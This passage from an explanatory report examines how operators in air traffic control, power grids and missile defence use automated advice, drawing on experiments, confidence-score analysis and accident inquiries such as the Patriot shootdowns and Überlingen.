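The researchers conclude that transparency has two opposite effects. Other things being equal, people who found the AI more transparent adopted wrong advice less often. But they also tended to think the AI more competent and to hold it more responsible for the outcome, and both beliefs were associated with adopting wrong advice more often. In their statistical model, the harmful effect (0.43) is larger than the helpful one (0.26), so the net effect is a small increase in the adoption of wrong advice.

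This seems plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers randomly assigned who saw explanations, though they could not assign who found the AI transparent, thought it competent or held it responsible. Participants also gave these ratings after the 12 tasks, so people who had often followed the AI may have rated it highly to make sense of having done so. The most direct test compares people who saw explanations with people who did not. The correlation between seeing explanations and adopting wrong advice was only 0.105, which could easily be chance in a sample of 200.

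So the experiment does not settle whether explanations increase acceptance of wrong advice. But it gives no sign that they reduce it, and most organisations would expect an explanation to do at least that.

Controllers might benefit more from explanations than these participants did. Knowing that a car's age lowered the estimate doesn't help much if you have no idea how much age should matter. But a controller who sees a projected track can judge whether an aircraft of that type would fly it.

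### Advice that resembles the controller's own

Controllers solve conflicts in different ways, and some apparent distrust of an assistant may be disagreement about method. Westin (2017) studied this in *Strategic Conformance*. Sixteen experienced controllers solved the same conflict four times without realising it. Later, they received what looked like automated advice on that conflict, but was either a replay of their own solution or a colleague's different but also safe solution.

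Controllers accepted their own solutions more often and responded to them faster, but still disagreed with them in 25% of cases. Even an assistant that imitated a controller perfectly would therefore not get complete agreement. This may be partly because people do not repeat themselves exactly. Westin analysed how controllers had solved the conflicts by hand and found that each controller usually kept to the same general approach, such as turning one aircraft behind the other, but varied the direction and size of the turn. Controllers agreed much less with one another.

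Westin also warns that an assistant that imitates the controller could gain acceptance and trust regardless of how reliable it is. Imitation would also make agreement between the two a weaker sign that a plan is right. Suppose a controller and an assistant plan independently and each is right 90% of the time. When they agree, the plan is right about 99% of the time, even if they always make the same mistake when both are wrong. If the assistant instead copies the controller perfectly, they always agree and the plan is right only 90% of the time, but the controller will probably find the agreement just as reassuring.

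Westin, Borst and colleagues studied imitation and transparency together in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*. Their experiment was part of SESAR, the European programme to modernise air traffic management. It involved 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden, 32 of whom were included in the analysis. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they received advice that followed their own habits, followed the group's habits, or came from an optimising program that ignored both. The simplest display showed only the recommended heading. A fuller one added a diagram of the headings that would cause a conflict, and the fullest also stated in words how far apart the aircraft should pass.

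Personal advice was not clearly better than the alternatives. In one Italian scenario, controllers agreed most with the optimised advice, and in one Swedish scenario they agreed with it least. The personal models were also somewhat unreliable because there was too little data to train a separate model for each controller. The researchers instead built them from patterns in each person's earlier solutions.

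Differences in how far apart controllers like to keep aircraft seem to explain much of the variation. The optimised advice was designed to keep aircraft 6.6 or 7.7 miles apart in Italy and more than ten miles apart in Sweden. Controllers generally responded better when this distance was close to the one they preferred.

Showing controllers more of the assistant's reasoning had no significant overall effect, and if anything they responded less favourably. In one Italian scenario with the fullest display, controllers whose preferences were close to the assistant's target typically did not change the distance, while the others changed it by a median of 2.6 miles.

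Westin and colleagues argue that transparency should aim for understanding, which need not increase acceptance. This seems right, because a controller who wants ten miles of separation and can see that the assistant is aiming for seven can more easily change the advice, and an acceptance rate would wrongly count that change as a failure. But all the optimised targets were above the legal minimum of five miles, so these controllers were correcting the assistant's preferences. Nobody tested whether the same displays would help them notice an unsafe turn.

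Displays can also influence what controllers want to do in the first place. In another of Westin's experiments, nine trainees used a diagram that showed more about the relationship between the conflicting aircraft. They understood it better than a simpler diagram and solved more of the conflicts by changing speed.

In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025) looked at whether experience matters. They recruited 11 experts, most of them instructors, and 10 students near the end of their training. A program searched for the best solution to each conflict. One display showed only that solution. The other shaded safe changes of route green and unsafe ones red, so a controller could see whether turning the other way would also have worked.

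Brain recordings suggested that shading slightly lowered mental workload for both experts and students, and participants were more willing to use the tool with it. In interviews, though, the experts favoured the plain solution, worrying that shading would clutter the display and hide something critical. Participants thought shading would be more useful in training and planning than in live control.

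Workload may have been lower because the shading made the advice easier to check, or because participants checked it less. The experiment did not measure whether they could spot a bad solution, which would have settled the question. It had only 21 participants and one scored scenario per display, so the experts' practical objections seem at least as informative as the brain recordings.

### Several options instead of one

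The shading usefully shows alternatives as well as an answer. GridOptions, the tool at the Dutch grid operator TenneT, goes further and gives operators several plans to choose from.

When forecasts show that a power line will be overloaded, operators can often relieve it by changing how lines connect at substations. This is much cheaper than paying power stations to change their output, but there are far too many combinations for a person to compare. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes the first version of a tool that searches these combinations for nine substations. It calculates the power flows for each permitted combination through the next day, drops those that would overload the grid, and links the rest into day-long plans. It then selects a varied set of plans that do well on different objectives, which cover how heavily the lines are loaded, both normally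 and after a single failure, and how simple the plan is to carry out. Fairly simple plans often reduced the load on congested lines by 10–20%.

Operators see the plans in a table, with colours marking the hours when a line is close to or over its limit. One plan might remove every overload but require switching all day, while another leaves a slight overload for an hour and requires two changes in the morning. Operators can then open the detailed flows and a drawing of each substation.

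The table gives controllers evidence for and against each plan, without a single recommendation to anchor on. It is less useful for catching errors, because all the plans use the same forecast and the same model of the grid. If the forecast misses a sunny afternoon in an area full of solar panels, every row will be wrong in the same way.

The full method produces about 20 to 30 plans a day, and operators have to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before they can use it. To avoid overloading them, TenneT started with a fixed shortlist, which it planned to update perhaps once a month after going through the new plans with the operators. The shortlist will miss the best plan on some days, but it lets operators learn each plan's weaknesses, which would be impractical if the plans changed every evening.

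Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested GridOptions with all eight senior operators who use it. They all completed 11 tasks, four of them without any help, and their trust averaged 69 out of 100. Reported workload was close to zero and usability was excellent, but these scores came from only three operators, two of whom the researchers had picked because they did so well on the tasks.

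None of the tests included poor advice. The paper suggests that showing several options reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance, which is a reasonable hypothesis, but nobody has yet tested it on this tool. One hint about checking comes from the recordings, in which operators sometimes skipped the substation drawing because they already knew which switches the plan involved. This saves time while the shortlist stays the same, but it could lead to mistakes after an update.

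### How much explanation fits

How much of the assistant's reasoning operators can use depends on how soon they must act. As that moment approaches, the forecast becomes more certain but there is less time to decide. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026), which had TenneT operators think aloud as they worked, therefore proposes a different kind of help for each stage. The day before, operators would explore plans for several possible forecasts. During the day, they would weigh the costs and risks of a few plans. In an emergency, they would tell the program which region to search, give it less than five minutes, and adopt one plan. These are only proposals, but they fit what operators said about their work.

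Controllers handling aircraft have even less time. Sadler and colleagues note that someone in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its expected result, and that reading the reasons could cause a harmful delay. A rough calculation supports this. On Lijo's curve, if thirty seconds of checking catches 80% of errors, ten seconds of looking at the traffic catches about 42%. An explanation that takes ten seconds to read must reveal at least that many errors or make the rest of the check much more effective. At four words a second, it can be about 40 words long, and it is hard to write 40 words about a routine left turn that would reveal four in ten errors.

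A controller with twenty seconds to deal with the crossing airliners would probably do best with an explanation shown on the radar picture. It could include the projected track, the expected passing distance, and a mark where data is missing, such as the weather to the left. The mark is arguably the most valuable, since it directs the controller's attention to where the assistant lacks data. The full reasons could be one click away, although the vehicle experiments suggest that people won't reliably open them when the advice is wrong.

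The amount of explanation needed varies by job. Cartocci and colleagues expect tower controllers, who must act at once, to need the shortest explanations, and en-route controllers to benefit most from detailed ones. Traffic planners with hours to decide could compare a recommended route with the alternatives. A pilot obeying a collision-avoidance order has no time for an explanation.

Some of the explaining can happen before the shift. TenneT's operators can understand a plan from one row of a table because they have already worked through it with the engineers. Controllers could likewise study an assistant's typical advisories beforehand, including some bad ones, and would then need far less explanation when a similar one appeared while they were busy.

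## Accidents in which automated advice was followed or missed

Trusting the wrong advice has killed people in missile defence and aviation, whereas participants in laboratory studies only lose points. Official inquiries have sometimes reconstructed these decisions to the second. The best-documented cases involve older systems that apply fixed rules instead of learning from data, but their users still had to judge a computer's output in a minute or less, often without knowing what information it lacked.

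### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main defence against missiles and aircraft. Its radar tracks objects, and its software classifies them. In semi-automatic mode, a crew member must authorise the launch, but in automatic mode the system fires unless somebody stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

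The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a missile battery's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). They queried the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which automatically answers a coded radio signal, and fired when they got no reply.

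The crew did check with an IFF query, but this could hardly have exposed the error because the software already treated a missing IFF reply as a sign of a missile. The RAF's board of inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display.

Other checks might have worked better. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used, although a power failure might have prevented that reply too. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture. The crew could also have waited, and the board thought that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting is dangerous if the missile is real, and the crew's training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system.

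The crew may have had more time than the British summary suggests. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, three minutes passed between the Tornado's classification and its destruction, but that includes the missile's flight time, so it may still be consistent with a one-minute decision.

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators found the crew had fired within the rules and in what it believed was self-defense. The British board put much of the responsibility on those rules and on the software's criteria, which covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. It thought criteria based on the known threat from Iraq would have been much narrower.

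Commanders responded by having batteries keep their launchers on standby, so that people could check again before anything fired. This safeguard contributed to the loss of the F/A-18. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile at the predicted location, and the interceptor homed in on the F/A-18 instead.

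The officer either didn't know or had forgotten which mode the batteries were in, and nothing in the order made the consequence clear, so nobody knowingly accepted the system's advice. An Army board recommended a reprimand because the officer had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for decades, calls the board's reasoning hindsight bias and argues that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do.

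### An error rate per aircraft and per alarm

Patriot's two mistaken shootdowns were rare relative to the number of flights. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, so there was about one mistaken shootdown per 20,000 sorties. But American batteries fired in only 11 engagements, according to Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), so 18% of their engagements were against friendly aircraft.

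The second figure is closer to what a crew needs, because the crew has to judge alarms, which are a tiny and unusual selection of everything the radar tracks. Suppose that software recognises all nine of the ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas and mistakes one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile. It then raises nine true alarms and about four false ones. Although the software misidentifies only 0.01% of friendly sorties, about 30% of its alarms are false.

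The type of alarm also mattered. American crews engaged ten supposed ballistic missiles, and nine were real. The only supposed anti-radiation missile they engaged was the Tornado. One case is very little evidence, but the British board's point about the Iraqi threat suggests that commanders could have told crews beforehand to be more doubtful of anti-radiation missile alarms. That would have improved the resolution of the crews' trust without asking them to distrust the whole system.

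Patriot crews had little chance to learn where the system was weak. Operational tests had shown that it misclassified tracks, but Hawley found that these findings never reached operator training or procedures. There were also anecdotal reports of near-shootdowns in the 1991 Gulf War. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), operators had lost skill at following the wider air picture because their training had focused on ballistic missiles for 12 years.

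After the second shootdown, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a unit to get permission, so the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, but if they had, excessive distrust might also have killed people.

### The Navy's different approach

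The US Navy's Aegis system does much the same job from warships as the Army's Patriot does from land. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares how the two services use these systems. Army guidance before the Iraq war made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode. The Navy preferred human judgement. Several sailors worked to identify each track, and training manuals warned that the equipment could fail.

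The Navy's approach carries the opposite risk. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. The ship was fighting Iranian boats at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. An analyst quoted by the American Homefront Project (2025) puts less blame on the crew, saying that a screen can be deceptive. Both accounts may be right, since a display can show the correct altitude in a way that is hard to notice under stress.

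This comparison shows that an organisation can influence how people use automation without changing the machine. It can't show which policy is safer, because the accidents are few and 15 years apart, and Patriot crews were mainly watching for ballistic missiles, which leave less time for discussion.

### The Gettysburg shootdown

In December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg mistakenly fired at two F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One crew ejected before a missile destroyed their jet. A second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. The Navy released a heavily redacted inquiry report a year later.

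The crew of USS Gettysburg mistook Navy jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment and Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been failing for weeks, but the sailors on watch did not know the IFF was not working. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and the radar plane overhead was also having problems. Several sources that the crew might normally have checked against one another were therefore unreliable at the same time.

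*Five minutes of chaos* (Marine Corps Times, 2025) reports that investigators cited an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. That belief affects how controllers interpret a missing IFF reply. If working IFF gets a reply from 99 friendly aircraft in 100 and never from a missile, a missing reply is 100 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft. If IFF is broken, a missing reply is equally likely from both and doesn't help distinguish them. A prominent warning that IFF was down could have been more useful than any explanation of how the ship's computers had classified the jets.

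The ship fired the two missiles about a minute apart. The inquiry nevertheless concluded that sailors across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required" to prevent the incident, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). Somebody called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." But Marine Corps Times reports that the officer overseeing the battle didn't order a cease-fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement.

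It is less clear how much the crew's reliance on technology contributed. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) says that investigators criticised people up and down the chain of command for relying too much on the ship's technology, but put most of the blame on the commanding officer. The public summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) mentions poor training, backup and cohesion, but not technology. Yet according to TWZ, officials told reporters that the IFF problem affected other ships too, and that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

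The public accounts do not establish whether software or a sailor first labelled the jets as missiles, so it is too early to call this a clear case of automation bias. They do show that having people decide offers little protection when those people depend on faulty equipment and nobody has told them about the fault.

### Conflicting instructions over Überlingen

The mid-air collision over Überlingen, in southern Germany, happened partly because a crew rejected correct automated advice. On the night of July 1, 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane were converging at 36,000 feet. A controller in Zurich was handling the whole airspace alone, on two radar screens ten feet apart. Maintenance had disabled his visual conflict alert. It had also disabled the main telephone system, so a German controller who saw the danger called three times without getting through.

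The timeline in the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* shows how little time everyone had.

| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on both aircraft, orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 19 | The controller tells the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft is ahead to their right, when it is to their left |
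| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent while the controller is busy at the other screen |
| 0 | The aircraft collide, killing all 71 people on board |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that the TCAS advice was to climb, but the commander answered that the controller was guiding them down. The crew had understood the automated advice but chose the controller's instruction. The airline's manual supported that choice because it ranked the controller's instructions above TCAS. The Boeing's crew followed their training and obeyed TCAS. Their autopilot was off within about two seconds of the TCAS order, according to the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German inquiry.

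The controller's plan would have made sense if the Boeing had stayed level, as he had good reason to expect. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, so a Boeing still at 36,000 feet would have passed about 1,100 feet above the Tupolev. The inquiry found that he had acted too late to guarantee the required separation, but the aircraft would probably have missed each other. They collided because the Boeing's crew followed TCAS while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller. If both crews had followed TCAS, the aircraft would probably also have missed each other.

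The controller could learn of the TCAS orders only from the pilots. Seven seconds after the orders were issued, he repeated an instruction that now directly contradicted one of them. The Boeing's crew reported their order 23 seconds after receiving it, when the controller was attending to another aircraft. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* notes that the Tupolev's crew never reported theirs.

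More checking in the cockpit would not have been a good remedy. The BFU warned that pilots who stop to clarify a TCAS order with the controller may run out of time to avoid the other aircraft. When two sources of advice can conflict and crews have only a few seconds to act, somebody has to decide beforehand which takes priority and teach every crew the same rule. The BFU found that international rules, manufacturers' guidance and airlines' procedures were incomplete and partly contradictory.

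### Whether complacency explains an accident

The Army general who asked for a study of the Patriot shootdowns complained of the crews' "lack of vigilance" and "absolute trust in automation". In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued that labels such as complacency explain very little. If investigators infer complacency from the fact that a crew missed an error, they can't then use it to explain why the crew missed the error.

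Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 that researchers can measure complacency independently of the outcome, for example by recording how often people look at the raw data behind an automated display. The spacecraft experiment by Bahner and colleagues supports this claim, because participants' earlier checking helped predict who would catch the false diagnosis.

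This answers the objection to the concept, but not the objection to using it in accident inquiries. Nobody seems to have recorded how thoroughly the crew that fired on the Tornado had checked earlier tracks, or worked out how much checking would have been optimal. The label also fits the known facts badly, since the crew queried the IFF, followed the rules and fired at what their screen showed as a missile heading for them.

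Trust may still have contributed. The British board thought that a delay would probably have saved the Tornado, and crews who trust their system less might well have waited longer. An Army trainer could test this by giving crews with different training the same ambiguous track in a simulator and measuring how long they wait and what else they check. The test would also show how often the more cautious crews let a real missile through, which accident investigators have no reason to measure.

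### The successes that nobody investigates

Accidents give a biased sample of controllers' decisions. When a controller accepts good advice, there is usually no accident and nobody opens an inquiry. If a control room accepts every advisory, each accident caused by bad advice will involve somebody who accepted it, however many lives the same policy has saved. Investigators can learn a lot from such accidents about how bad advice goes unnoticed, but not how often accepting advice was a mistake.

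Harm from rejecting good advice is also harder to recognise. Überlingen is an exception because the flight recorders preserved both the correct order and the crew's decision to ignore it. If a missile gets through because the defenders hesitated, people may blame only the enemy. A grid operator who rejects a good plan and pays for a more expensive one will probably never face an inquiry.

Patriot's successes are also unusually well documented. The Defense Science Board reported that crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. It counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

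A rough calculation shows why these successes matter. Suppose that more cautious crews would have saved all three airmen, but that each of the nine real missiles would then have had some chance of getting through and killing ten people on average. Caution would have led to more deaths than it prevented if that chance had been greater than one in 30. The ten deaths and the assumption that caution would have prevented both shootdowns are invented, so this does not justify the Army's policy. The calculation also assumes equal caution towards every missile, but crews could have waited longer only for supposed anti-radiation missiles and fired at ballistic missiles as quickly as before.

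## Confidence scores and warnings

Patriot crews could have saved their caution for the doubtful classifications if their screens had marked them. Many AI assistants can give each advisory a confidence score, an estimate of the chance that it is right. Language models can also express confidence in words. A controller without time to check everything can then start with the advisories that have the lowest scores. This helps only if low-scored advice is more likely to be wrong, and if people still respond to warnings after many false alarms.

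### A correct score that doesn't help

A confidence score can be perfectly calibrated without helping a controller decide which advisories to check. If an assistant is right 95% of the time, a score of "95%" on every advisory is calibrated, but the controller can't use it to pick out the ones more likely to be wrong.

To be useful, the score also needs resolution, meaning it must be lower for advisories that are more likely to be wrong. Suppose an assistant gives 100 advisories, five of them wrong, and the controller has time to check 20. The makers then improve the scores without changing the advice. The new version marks 80 advisories "99.5%" and 20 "77%", and both figures are correct, so on average 0.4 of the 80 and 4.6 of the 20 are wrong. If a check catches 80% of errors, the results are as follows.

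| | "95%" on everything | "99.5%" or "77%" |
|---|---|---|
| Advisories the controller checks | any 20 | the 20 marked "77%" |
| Wrong advisories among those 20 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Errors caught | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Errors that get through | 4.2 | 1.3 |

The Brier score, a common way to grade such scores, reflects little of this improvement. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting right advice as 1 and wrong advice as 0, so lower is better. It falls by 17%, from 0.0475 to 0.0394, although the controller catches more than four times as many errors. A buyer would learn more by asking what share of an assistant's errors are among the advisories that a controller would have time to check.

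Calibration still matters for deciding when to stop checking. With the penalties used earlier, a careful check is worthwhile only if more than about 0.87% of advisories are wrong, so the controller should leave the ones marked "99.5%" alone even when there is time to spare. If the assistant marked the same two groups "90%" and "60%", the first 20 checks would be just as useful, but the controller might also check the other 80, losing about 3 on each.

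### A budget for the operator's attention

Warnings take up attention, so an assistant shouldn't issue too many. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition whose scoring took this demand on attention into account. According to *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025), the competition was one of a series that the French grid operator RTE began in 2019 to encourage research on reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward.

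Each competing program, or agent, ran a simulated power grid through 24 separate weeks in five-minute steps. The agent could disconnect or reconnect lines, rearrange the connections at a substation, or change the output of power stations. About once a day, a simulated opponent cut a line for several hours. Lines that stayed overloaded too long disconnected automatically, which could overload others. The agent failed if any customers lost power.

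An agent that had low confidence in its own actions could send the operator an alarm naming one of three regions where it predicted trouble. Each alarm used 1 unit of an attention budget, which recovered by 1.5 units a day up to a maximum of 3. An agent with a full budget could send three alarms in quick succession, but it then had to wait 16 hours to send another and two days for the budget to refill.

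When an agent failed, its alarm counted only if it had come 10 to 60 minutes beforehand. Later than that, an operator would have no time to study the problem, and an earlier alarm would not be specific enough. Marot and colleagues considered 35 minutes ideal. For an alarm *m* minutes before the failure, the score was

100 × (1 − |35 − *m*| / 25) × *F*

where *F* is 1 if the alarm named the right region and 0.67 if it did not. An alarm 25 minutes ahead is ten minutes from the ideal, so it earns 100 × (1 − 10/25) = 60 points, or about 40 for the wrong region. A failure without a valid alarm cost 200 points, and a week without a failure earned 100. (The scores listed for individual runs are more generous. They fit a formula that squares the fraction, which would give 84 and 56 points.) Alarms made up 30% of the final score, and the rest depended on the cost of running the grid.

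The competition had 100 participants. The two best agents each kept the power on in 16 of the 24 weeks. The winner gave valid warnings for five of its eight failures, and the runner-up for four.

This is far better than chance. At the winner's rate of 0.63 alarms a day, randomly timed alarms would have had only about a 2% chance of giving valid warning of any particular failure. But the winner ran the grid for about 132 days in all, so it must have sent more than 80 alarms, and only roughly one in 17 gave valid warning of a failure. Some of the others may have pointed to real dangers that the agent then averted, though an operator who dropped other work to respond might not have found them worth the interruption.

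The agents were also poor at locating the trouble. Their scores imply that they identified the right region in only one of their nine valid alarms, whereas guessing would have been right in about three.

The winner seems to have done better partly because it was slower to raise an alarm. It looked up to four steps ahead and sent an alarm only if it found no sequence of actions that would relieve an overload. The runner-up reacted to overloads more readily and spent 10% of the time with too little budget for another alarm, compared with 1.5% for the winner. In one January week, the runner-up sent its last alarm more than an hour before it failed and did not have enough budget left to send another.

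Marot and colleagues also tried a simple rule that sent an alarm whenever a line was out of service and another was overloaded. With an agent that never did anything, the rule gave valid warnings in 14 of 24 month-long runs, but with a much more capable agent it did so in only 10. A better rule, which also simulated the loss of further lines, raised these figures to 21 and 13. The capable agent solves the obvious problems that defeat the inactive one, so it fails only on less obvious problems. A good assistant may likewise make fewer errors, but its errors may be harder to predict.

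No operators took part in the competition, so nobody could step in after a good alarm, and each of these failures still ended in a blackout. The attention budget is a very simple model of a person, since every alarm lowers it by 1, whether useful or not. It also does little to discourage false alarms when it is full, because any further recovery would be wasted. The competition measured how far the agents deserved trust, but it can't show whether operators would have trusted them or prevented any blackouts. Marot and colleagues concluded that even the two best agents were not yet trustworthy enough.

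### Forecasting an agent's failure

AI4REALNET, a European research project (2023 to March 2027) on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic, has since developed the idea further. It has released its grid software as open source under the name AINETUS. LF Energy, which hosts the software, says on its *AINETUS* page that uncertainty estimates are a core component and that "smart alarm management" is still planned.

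One of its tools, documented in AINETUS's *Forecast RL Agent Failure*, predicts up to an hour ahead whether an agent will fail if a particular line goes out of service. It works on the grid from the 2021 competition. The tool forecasts demand and generation an hour ahead and estimates how far off that forecast might be. It then estimates how unfamiliar the current state of the grid is to the agent. A classifier trained on many simulated line outages combines these estimates with measures such as how heavily the lines are loaded to produce a probability of failure.

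The measure of unfamiliarity comes from a neural network that learns to imitate the agent. For each of the *K* actions, the network produces a number that starts at 1 and grows with the evidence for that action. Unfamiliarity is *K* divided by the sum of these numbers. With ten actions, it falls from 10/10, or 1, when there is no evidence for any of them to 10/100, or 0.1, when there are a total of 90 units of evidence.

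Separating the two kinds of uncertainty could help an operator decide what to do. If the forecast is vague because clouds are passing over solar panels, it may be worth waiting for a better one. But waiting probably won't help when the situation is unlike any the agent has encountered, so the operator should plan to take over.

The tool also uses two language models to turn the classifier's behaviour into short rules, which a program then translates into English. One rule predicts failure after the loss of a certain line if the most heavily loaded line is at 82% of its limit or more. Another rule requires an unfamiliarity of at least 0.79, but in the English version this becomes at most 0.79. The mismatch may be only a slip in the documentation, but an operator who believed the English version would be reassured when they ought to be worried.

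It is unclear how well such forecasts would work in a control room. Lehna and Hassouna (2024), in *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization*, predicted failures of similar agents and, in 87% of cases, correctly classified whether the grid would survive. That figure doesn't show how many warnings would be false, which depends heavily on how rare failures are. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NetWork operation*, AI4REALNET's official report to September 2025, describes 62 performance indicators and protocols for measuring operators' trust and workload, but gives no results from operators.

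### People given confidence labels

The experiment with uninhabited vehicles in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* tested confidence information on people. For 67 of the 131 students, each recommendation was labelled "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". The researchers told these students that the labels meant a 90% or 60% chance of being correct. This was true, so the labels were perfectly calibrated. They also had good resolution, because half of the recommendations carried each label but 20 of every 25 wrong ones were marked "somewhat confident".

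They made no difference to overall results, although the students clearly took notice of them.

| | No labels | With labels, all advice | "Highly confident" | "Somewhat confident" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 88% | 89% | 91% | 87% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 73% | 72% | 64% | 74% |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.3 s | 11.1 s | 10.3 s | 12.0 s |

Students accepted more advice, both right and wrong, when the confidence label was high and less when it was low. They did not become better at telling right from wrong among pieces of advice with the same label. The researchers had hoped that a low label would lead students to consult the fuller display of the recommender's reasoning when it was most likely to reveal an error, but the labels had much the same effect with either display.

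The 64% figure is the most worrying. If an assistant is wrong because it never received a report of a thunderstorm, nothing in its data will lower its confidence, so it will give its bad advice a high score. Controllers most need to catch these errors, and the label makes people less likely to catch them.

The experiment is a poor test of whether confidence scores can save time, though, because the students had no other task and couldn't use the seconds they saved on one recommendation for the next. They were right about 88% of the time with "highly confident" advice, and would have been right 90% of the time if they had accepted all of it. They could have stopped checking that half of the advice without doing any worse. A busy controller could have used those ten seconds per advisory to check the doubtful advisories.

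The researchers similarly note that in earlier studies where graded alarms improved performance, participants also had a second task. They also discuss an experiment McGuirl and Sarter published in 2006, in which confidence information made pilots less likely to follow wrong advice about icing. But the low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so pilots could do well by rejecting all of it. Some did, and so rejected the correct advice too.

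Having a second task doesn't guarantee that an extra warning level will help, either. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots do a steering task while watching a traffic display for conflicts. The alert had either two levels or three, with the extra level for possible conflicts. In an experiment with 12 pilots, the extra level led to faster responses when steering was easy but slower ones when it was hard. Overall, the three-level alert was no better. An intermediate warning may require an extra judgement when people are least able to make it.

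### Why most warnings about rare errors are false

As with Patriot's alarms, the share of warnings that are false depends on how rare the real errors are. Let *b* be the share of advisories that are wrong, *s* the chance that a wrong one triggers a warning, and *q* the chance that a right one does. The share of warnings that are true is then

*b*·*s* / (*b*·*s* + (1 − *b*)·*q*)

Suppose a warning appears on 80% of wrong advisories and on only 5% of right ones.

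| Advisories that are wrong | True warnings per 1,000 advisories | False warnings per 1,000 advisories | Share of warnings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 1% | 8 | about 50 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 0.8 | about 50 | 1.6% |

The warning distinguishes right advice from wrong equally well in every row. Only the assistant's accuracy improves, which makes the warnings look less reliable because a larger share of them are false alarms. Vendors who improve their assistant's advice might be surprised that controllers pay less attention to its warnings.

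Controllers learn from experience how often warnings are true. Suppose a controller at first expects 90% of warnings to be true when only 14% are. Under the delta rule with a learning rate of 0.1, that estimate will on average fall to about 23% after 20 warnings. The new estimate is more accurate, but the controller would be wrong to conclude that warnings are not worth checking. If 14% of flagged advisories are wrong, a flagged advisory is 14 times as likely to be wrong as the average one, and a careful check is easily worthwhile under the penalties given earlier. If only 1.6% were wrong, a careful check would still be worthwhile, but a hurried one would not.

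Psychologists call the tendency to ignore such warnings or respond to them late the cry-wolf effect. Designers often accept it because they consider a missed danger worse than a false alarm, and so set the threshold for a warning low. Wickens and Colcombe found some support for this choice. In both of their experiments, the alerting system was right 75% of the time. When they changed its errors from an even split between false alarms and misses to four false alarms for every miss, pilots complied less with the alerts but judged conflicts more accurately and steered better. This was probably because they could trust the absence of an alert and so spent less time watching the traffic themselves.

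However, more than half of the aircraft in these experiments were on course for a conflict. Even with the alert set to give more false alarms, 42 of its 58 two-level alerts were true, a much higher share than in a control room where five warnings in six are false.

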